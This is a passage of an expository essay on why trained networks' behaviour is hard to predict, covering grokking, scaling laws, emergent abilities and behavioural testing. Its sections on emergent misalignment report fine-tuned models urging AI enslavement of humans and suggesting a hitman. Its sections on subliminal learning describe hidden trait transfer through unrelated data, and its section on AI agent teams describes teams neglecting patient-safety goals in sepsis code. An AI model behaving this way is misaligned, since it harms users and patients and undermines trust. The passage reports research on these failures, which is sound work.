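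Wolfram acknowledges that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", which people can describe in simple terms. Researchers can examine a network's internal workings to investigate whether its useful behaviour falls inside such a pocket. One of the first networks they examined in detail contained a very orderly mechanism.

### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes small transformers trained to fill the gaps in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. On this clock, 3 ÷ 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 is 100, which is 3 hours past 97. The table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data indicated that 4 comes after 3.

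The network got almost all the training entries right in fewer than 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of being able to fill in the others until about step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000, it filled those in almost perfectly too. Power and colleagues called this late jump "grokking".

We would expect the early success from an update that reduces errors on the examples. The late success is much harder to explain, because few errors remained to correct. There are about 10⁹²⁵⁰ ways to fill in the missing half of the table, and they all fit the training half equally well. The delay was also very sensitive to the amount of data. When the network trained on only 25–30% of a table of ways to combine reorderings of five objects, training on 1% less of the table increased the typical delay by 40–50%. The network failed to learn some tables within the 100,000 steps allowed. It did not learn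 *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* even with 95% of the entries.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Theirs was a transformer with one layer, which they trained on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. Its method for adding *a* and *b* goes roughly like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes *ka*/113 of a full turn, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. It does this for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
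2. Combine the two angles with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. This gives the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, work out the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c* at each frequency, and add up the results. A cosine is largest when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

For example, with a frequency of 1, 100 + 50 becomes 150/113 of a turn, which ends in the same place as 37/113, the position of the correct answer, 37. With only that frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. Adding several frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did much worse when they removed any one of its five frequencies, but that its loss fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

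Nobody had specified this method, and the way it formed also explains the delay. The update rule included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. For about 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the examples. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the method with angles, but the test scores did not reveal this because its answers to new sums stayed poor. Then weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had become redundant, and performance on new sums rose sharply.

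Researchers explained grokking only after they had seen it, and the explanation has gaps. Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden progress by measuring how well the network did with only its five frequencies, but they learned which five to use from the finished network. They also said they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Grokking isn't specific to neural networks either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace it to a mismatch between how the training loss and the test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to produce grokking in image and language tasks and to eliminate it in arithmetic.

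*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that memorising more examples requires larger weights, while a general method needs much the same weights for any number of examples. A network that has already grokked should therefore lose its ability to generalise if training continues on few enough examples, and experiments confirmed this prediction.

The orderly method is evidence against Wolfram's claim that training doesn't build structured mechanisms. This evidence comes from only one small network, whose task has a neat mathematical solution. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found a similar use of trigonometry in a very different kind of network, which adds numbers given as images.

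### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to change one aspect of its behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and its behaviour changed in areas unrelated to code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The fine-tuning data were 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no comment.

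Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of harmless questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

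Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention the examples imply matters more than the code itself. The effect isn't limited to code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers to questions outside those areas were misaligned, respectively.

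Each update only made the bad examples more likely. But a network uses the same weights for code and conversation, so a change that affects one will usually affect the other, and the update rule alone isn't enough to predict how. Betley and colleagues write that the first results surprised even researchers in the field.

The most popular explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthens the villainous ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified an internal feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of such features and found stories about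 villains and domination. When they strengthened a single feature, up to 62% of an ordinary model's answers were misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test. After normal fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers were misaligned, but when the experimenters blocked a small set of persona-related signals throughout fine-tuning, none were.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model takes on a new persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each of 822 prompts was to the average for the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. When they simply instructed a model to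 be evil, distance made no such difference. Putting the same examples in another format, such as writing medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

This is the closest anyone has come to predicting emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its scores afterwards. But the correlation of −0.73 overstates the method's accuracy. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported results from each network's best-performing layer. Another AI model scored the answers, and its scores correlated with a person's at only about 0.6. The method also ranks prompts within one experiment, so a developer can't use it to predict how much harm a new dataset will do.

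Both explanations may be partly right. The blocking experiment is strong evidence that persona-related signals carry the effect, at least in the models it covered, while distance may help determine which prompts trigger them. The evidence is mixed on whether all cases share one mechanism. The persona subspace study found a common core in four unrelated areas, but Li and colleagues found that removing a direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice worse.

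The measurements are also less reliable than the percentages suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and at first found that a few good examples could reverse it, but the reversal turned out to depend largely on the lengths of the answers in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) noted that measured rates change substantially with the choice of judge or threshold, and still described the reason for such broad generalisation as an open question.

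### Subliminal learning

The insecure code was visibly bad, but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to act as if obsessed with cats while it continued lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, and even produced answers like "Purrfect!", although the numbers never mentioned cats.

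A simpler version uses a teacher network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that its training ignores. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that these extra outputs change anyway, because they share earlier layers with the outputs that identify digits. A student network starts with the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on artificial images. Its training uses no real digits or labels, but the student still gains some ability to recognise digits.

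Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount *δ*. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about *Jδ*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This moves its weights by

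*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*,

where *J*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the directions of the two moves, we multiply them weight by weight and add up the results, which gives *η*|*Jδ*|². This is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves at least partly in the teacher's direction whenever the outputs register the teacher's change at all. Nothing in the argument depends on what the input is about, so random noise works too.

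For example, suppose the teacher's two weights move by 3 and 4, and the only output depends on just the first weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's first weight moves by 0.3, a tenth of the teacher's change, and its second weight doesn't move because it doesn't affect the output.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the student's first update, near the shared start. Later updates could go in other directions, especially if the teacher has moved far from that start. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the student's updates in the digit experiment pointed slightly in the right direction throughout training, which the theorem does not guarantee, and that this helped cause the transfer.

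The theorem covers the language models less well. A teacher that is only following an instruction to love cats has the same weights as the student, so *δ* is zero and the argument doesn't apply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that three open models picked up no trait when training adjusted all their weights. They did pick it up when training combined LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, with Adam, an update rule that rescales the step for each weight. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the student matched the data about as well but did not pick up the trait.

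The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so it does not cover the conditions under which subliminal learning in these models was strongest. It explains why a trait can pass through unrelated data, but not when the effect will be large enough to notice. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) still calls subliminal learning "a form of generalization that is hard to predict".

### Teams of AI agents

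Even complete knowledge of how one model behaves would not be enough to predict how a group of them will behave. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else were treated, so the agents could not meet both goals.

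Each team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, which could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, programs written by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

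Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, so they found fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. After the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4.

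This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because other differences between the runs could have affected both the agents' behaviour and the results. Another AI model, which had access to each run's outcome, judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested or fixed anything. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

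Trying out remedies tested the explanation more directly. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part, and have the manager write a shared safety document. This fits the explanation, since dividing the program into parts had left no agent responsible for safety, which is a property of the whole.

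Theory did not predict these results. Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao had published a mathematical analysis of diffusion of responsibility in 2025, which also suggests giving one agent authority over the outcome. But Srinivasan and colleagues note that it concerns whom to blame when several agents could each have prevented a harm, not whether agents will fail to act. Research on bystanders suggested what to test, but no one could have predicted from it that the same model would have the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

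## What can be forecast as models grow

Developers can often forecast a network's average error before they train it, though nobody can yet derive its particular behaviors from its training rule. They make the forecast with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to the errors of a series of small trained models, then extend the curve to a larger one. Like Scherr's model of time-sharing, the formula omits almost all the details of the system.

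### A worked forecast

The best-known scaling law for language models is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, *L*, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Researchers approximate this loss with the formula *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ, where *N* is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers find the constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to training runs.

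Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated that *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *a* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *b* = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.357 and the data term is 0.356, so the predicted loss is 2.53. With 100 times as many parameters and tokens, the two terms shrink to 0.072 and 0.066, and the predicted loss is 1.96. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs 10,000 times as much computation. The typical probability given to the correct token rises from about 8% for the smaller model to 14% for the larger one.

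These constants correct an earlier set from 2022, which came from much the same data. The two sets give these forecasts:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The largest models in the data had about 16 billion parameters. The forecasts nearly agree up to that size, and even at 100 billion parameters they differ by only 0.06, or 3%. But with the corrected constants, the forecast loss at 100 billion parameters is just 0.14 above the lowest possible loss, so a difference of 0.06 is large compared with the improvement still possible.

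### From Kaplan to GPT-4

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each tenfold increase has the same proportional effect. With the constants above, ten times as many parameters cut the size term to 45% of its previous value. They advised developers with a fixed computing budget to train very large models on relatively modest amounts of data.

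Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion, that size and data should grow at the same rate. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), popularised the formula above, which goes back to work by Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2020. The formula shows why the balance matters. If a developer makes the model 1% bigger and the dataset 1% smaller, the cost stays about the same. The size term falls by about *a*% of its value and the data term rises by about *b*% of its value. At the best split these changes cancel out, so

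*aA*/*N*ᵃ = *bB*/*D*ᵇ.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that *a* and *b* are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is almost the same for every compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter for their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla.

The paper recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, but the published constants from one of its fits implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the paper's graphs and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. They also found that rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the formula less accurate. The paper had given one exponent a range of 0.454 to 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with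 the paper's recommendation.

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler law, with computation as its only variable, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

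OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, its earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

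### How far the curves can stretch

A formula can describe existing results well and still forecast badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to all of the data from Hoffmann's team and got a close match. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less computation and then predicted runs that used up to 50 times as much, its accuracy fell.

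Their replacement is a simplified model of training itself. It treats the loss as a bowl with infinitely many directions, in which the error in direction *n* starts at *P*/*n*ᵖ, where *P* and *p* are fitted constants. A model with *N* parameters can reduce only the first *N* of these errors, and each training step shrinks them by a fixed fraction. The random choice of examples adds noise, which is smaller when each step uses more examples. The replacement can therefore predict the effect of using more examples per step, which Hoffmann's formula leaves out. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, it forecast losses more accurately than Hoffmann's formula, at up to 1,000 times the computation of the runs it was fitted to.

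Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning had led many researchers to conclude that models below about 100 million parameters were too erratic for such forecasts. Small models are much more sensitive than larger ones to the settings a developer has to choose, such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of random settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. When the researchers tried 4 settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

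Even well-tuned laws were reliable only over about one order of magnitude. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because each sample gave a different estimate of *E*. When the curves for two transformer designs were extended to very large models, the design predicted to perform better depended on whether each had its own value of *E* or the two shared one.

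### Laws for reinforcement learning

Developers now follow this first stage, called pre-training, with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. The natural measure is the share of problems it solves, which can't go above 100%, so a power law is a poor fit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve instead. In slightly different notation, the pass rate after an amount of computation *C* is

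*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀)/(1 + (*M*/*C*)ᵏ).

Here *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *R*max is the ceiling, *M* is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and *k* sets the curve's steepness. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later results followed it closely. But the curve applies only to the training method that produced it. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and nobody could have predicted that increase from the earlier curve.

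*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) reported less encouraging results. It compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, under which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. Over the next 150 steps, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, but one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, and the simpler law overestimated its scores. The early data were therefore not enough to choose between the laws. Forecasts at nearly twice the computation were good for mathematics but much less reliable for individual tests of programming and planning.

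The accuracy of a forecast can depend as much on how performance is measured as on which curve is fitted. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. The average game score did not extrapolate well, because scores need not rise in proportion to what an agent has learned. They therefore compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner, and calculated Elo ratings like those of chess players. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the computation would win about four times out of five. The trend held for up to 100 times the computation.

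Yet Zheng and colleagues argue that no such law holds for every environment. In one game, the best model size did not rise steadily with the budget, although the overall trend looked smooth. They connect this to interference between the things an agent has to learn.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Developers can't tell from a falling loss when a model will be able to add, translate or write a working program. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which larger models have but smaller ones lack, and which therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. This is a claim about test scores, unlike the philosophical definitions of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

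In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 per digit it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time, and at 0.95 it does so 60% of the time.

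The same reasoning fits the addition example quite well. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, then scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The last step is still the larger one, but it covers a 13-fold increase in model size, while the one before it covers only a doubling. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy per digit rose by about 64 percentage points over the earlier step and 44 over the last. Real errors are not independent, since a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits, so this is only a rough check.

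The jump still matters despite this reply, because someone who needs a correct sum cannot use one with nine correct digits out of ten. It is also harder to forecast than it looks, because small errors in estimating per-digit accuracy compound over many digits. A forecaster who expects an accuracy of 0.94 per digit when it is actually 0.96 will predict that the model gets 54% of ten-digit answers right, instead of 66%. The reply doesn't explain why some abilities still appear abruptly on a continuous measure, or why some scores fall as models grow.

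### How often task scores follow a smooth law

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores declined, rose before declining, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

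That percentage depends partly on how researchers set up their tests. The three researchers compared ten tasks that also appeared in another project and found that some changed category. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one project but followed a clean law in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. A reading test showed no trend in one project, mainly because that project's models had too narrow a range of losses. Better methods might remove some of the irregularity, but a developer can't assume in advance that a particular task will be predictable.

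### The part that chance plays

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the data. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At some sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size might therefore see a sudden jump at almost any point in this range, or a fairly smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

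They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they replaced its last layers with random weights 80 times and trained each version further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero. At 10%, the versions fell into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. A version of Qwen2.5 three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10% questions.

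The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of counting correct answers, so the scoring rule did not create them. This is the best evidence that Schaeffer's explanation is incomplete. The experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge, however, because the models near zero had mostly failed to learn how to answer a multiple-choice question.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the fully trained Pythia models, which come in several sizes, with ten seeds for each size and saved copies from many points in training. In one task, the model has to continue a sequence of numbers that it has already seen once. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned to do this, as did all ten with 410 million, but some of the smaller ones never did. The skill appeared abruptly, and at very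 different times even among models of the same size. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The researchers also found that the jump coincided with a change in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each point. Just before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly, and just after it, they focused on the previous token or the earlier copy of the sequence. When the researchers transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version of a model into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the skill.

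The researchers saw similar jumps when they trained transformers on cellular automata. The loss fell smoothly for short rows of cells and more abruptly for longer ones. With 512 cells the model made no progress, although each new cell still depended on only three old ones. Once the researchers steered its attention towards those three cells, it learned immediately, so the hard part of these tasks was finding the relevant cells. A smooth overall loss can hide such sudden changes, perhaps because it averages a huge number of separate predictions, which can improve at different times.

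### Forecasting one skill

Developers sometimes need to know whether the next model will have a skill that current models lack. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on tasks where they did no better than chance. Fine-tuning makes a skill appear in weaker models than usual. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, the researchers could estimate how capable a model must be to show the skill without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, this method could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times the computation would have the skill.

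Another approach is to forecast the loss and use it to predict the skill. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on some tasks start to improve only when the loss falls below a threshold. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicts the pass rate after a given amount of that training, and is a better predictor than the pass rate before it.

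The 2026 work by Lourie and colleagues relies on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, whatever their size or design. If the training data differs, two models with the same loss may be good at different things. This limits the approach, because developers often change their data, partly to give their models new skills.

### The record of human forecasters

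Forecasting AI progress is harder than fitting a curve, because forecasters also have to guess how much computation developers will buy and what new methods they will invent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

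In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts were more optimistic than most. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. A mathematician working with Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

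Some forecasts were better. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person about six hours, with an 80% success rate. In October, this seemed on track. Most forecasters had expected tasks of three hours, a level AI reached in April.

Todd attributes the misses to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd's forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly once it starts to rise. Since the same acceleration affected most of these questions, the misses are not independent, and they don't prove that forecasters will always be too cautious. Forecasters who now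 correct for them by assuming even faster progress could overestimate it.

### Which forecasts to trust

The evidence supports different degrees of confidence for different quantities:

| Quantity | Longest successful test | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, with the same method and similar data | 10,000 times the computation | Small errors in *E* matter more as the loss approaches it |
| Pass rate during reinforcement learning | About twice the computation | Early data may not show where the curve will level off |
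| Elo rating of game-playing agents | 100 times the computation | The trend may not exist in other games |
| Whether a new skill will appear | Up to four times the computation, in some cases | Chance affects which models learn it |
| Date when AI will reach a given test score | A year or so, on some questions | Forecasters have usually been too late |

Forecasts can be unreliable over shorter distances than the longest ones tested. GPT-4's developers had designed their training methods to behave predictably at different scales, while Hoffmann's formula had trouble with a gap of only 50 times. For loss, an error of a few per cent seems realistic at moderate distances, but no comparable figure exists for skills in general. A forecast for a skill near its threshold should therefore be a probability, such as a 60% chance that a model of a given size will learn it. Estimating that probability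 requires training several models that differ only in their random seeds, which is affordable for small models but seldom for the largest ones.

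## How trained models are studied by observation and experiment

When nobody can derive or forecast what a particular model will do, people have to study it to find out, much as Herbert Simon recommended. In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a field to do this in "Machine behaviour", an article that opens by quoting Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial*. They took ethology, the study of how animals behave in their surroundings, as their example. They observed that most people who studied AI systems had also built them.

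Rahwan and colleagues borrowed four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animals. Each can be answered without knowing the answers to the others. If a chatbot agrees with whatever its users say, we can ask what inside the network produces the agreement and how it developed during training, perhaps because people gave higher ratings to answers they liked. We can also ask what the behaviour achieves, such as bringing users back, and what the chatbot inherited from earlier models.

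They warned against treating machines as if they were animals or people. A trained network is in some ways much easier to study than an animal, because researchers can copy it, give every copy a different input, train it again from the start with one change, and record or alter any number inside it.

### What a clean test record proves

The most direct method is to give a model many inputs and check its outputs. One bad answer proves that the model can fail, but a model that has given many good answers may still fail on an input nobody has tested.

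If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, and smaller when *p* is larger. So if a model passes all 3,000, either its failure rate is below about 0.1% or the testers got a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians say that the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

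A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean a million failures in a billion uses. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would fail 100,000 times in a billion, yet it would have a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, testers would need three billion trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials are 100 situations, each reworded 30 times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a situation, the testers have only 100 independent results, and the limit is about 3%.

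The limit also applies only if people use the model in the way the testers did. Suppose the model passes every test but always fails on a kind of request that the tests left out, and that such requests make up 1% of real use. A billion uses would then include ten million failures. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has a reliable general way to tell when an input is too different from the training data. In one well-known case, image classifiers were much better at recognising cows on grass than cows on a beach, which a test with only pasture images would not have revealed.

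High scores on a test of ability are also hard to interpret. The questions may have been in the training data, and Nguyen cites work showing that small changes in the choice of tasks can change how methods rank. A low score may not mean that a model lacks the ability, since a different prompt or more computing time can bring it out.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues partly avoid the need for billions of trials by estimating the probability that a request would produce the bad behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did. That probability may be far too small to show up in an ordinary test. For a particular harmful sentence, they can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each token.

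They then look at how this probability varies among the most dangerous requests. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods, suggests a pattern for the largest values in a sample. If the probability for the worst request is 10⁻ᵏ, the pattern is that *k* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which *k* halves:

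| Number of different requests | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a thousand |
| 10,000 | About 3% |
| 100,000 | About 18% |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the first two rows already show the trend, and the tester can extend it to predict trouble at 100,000 requests.

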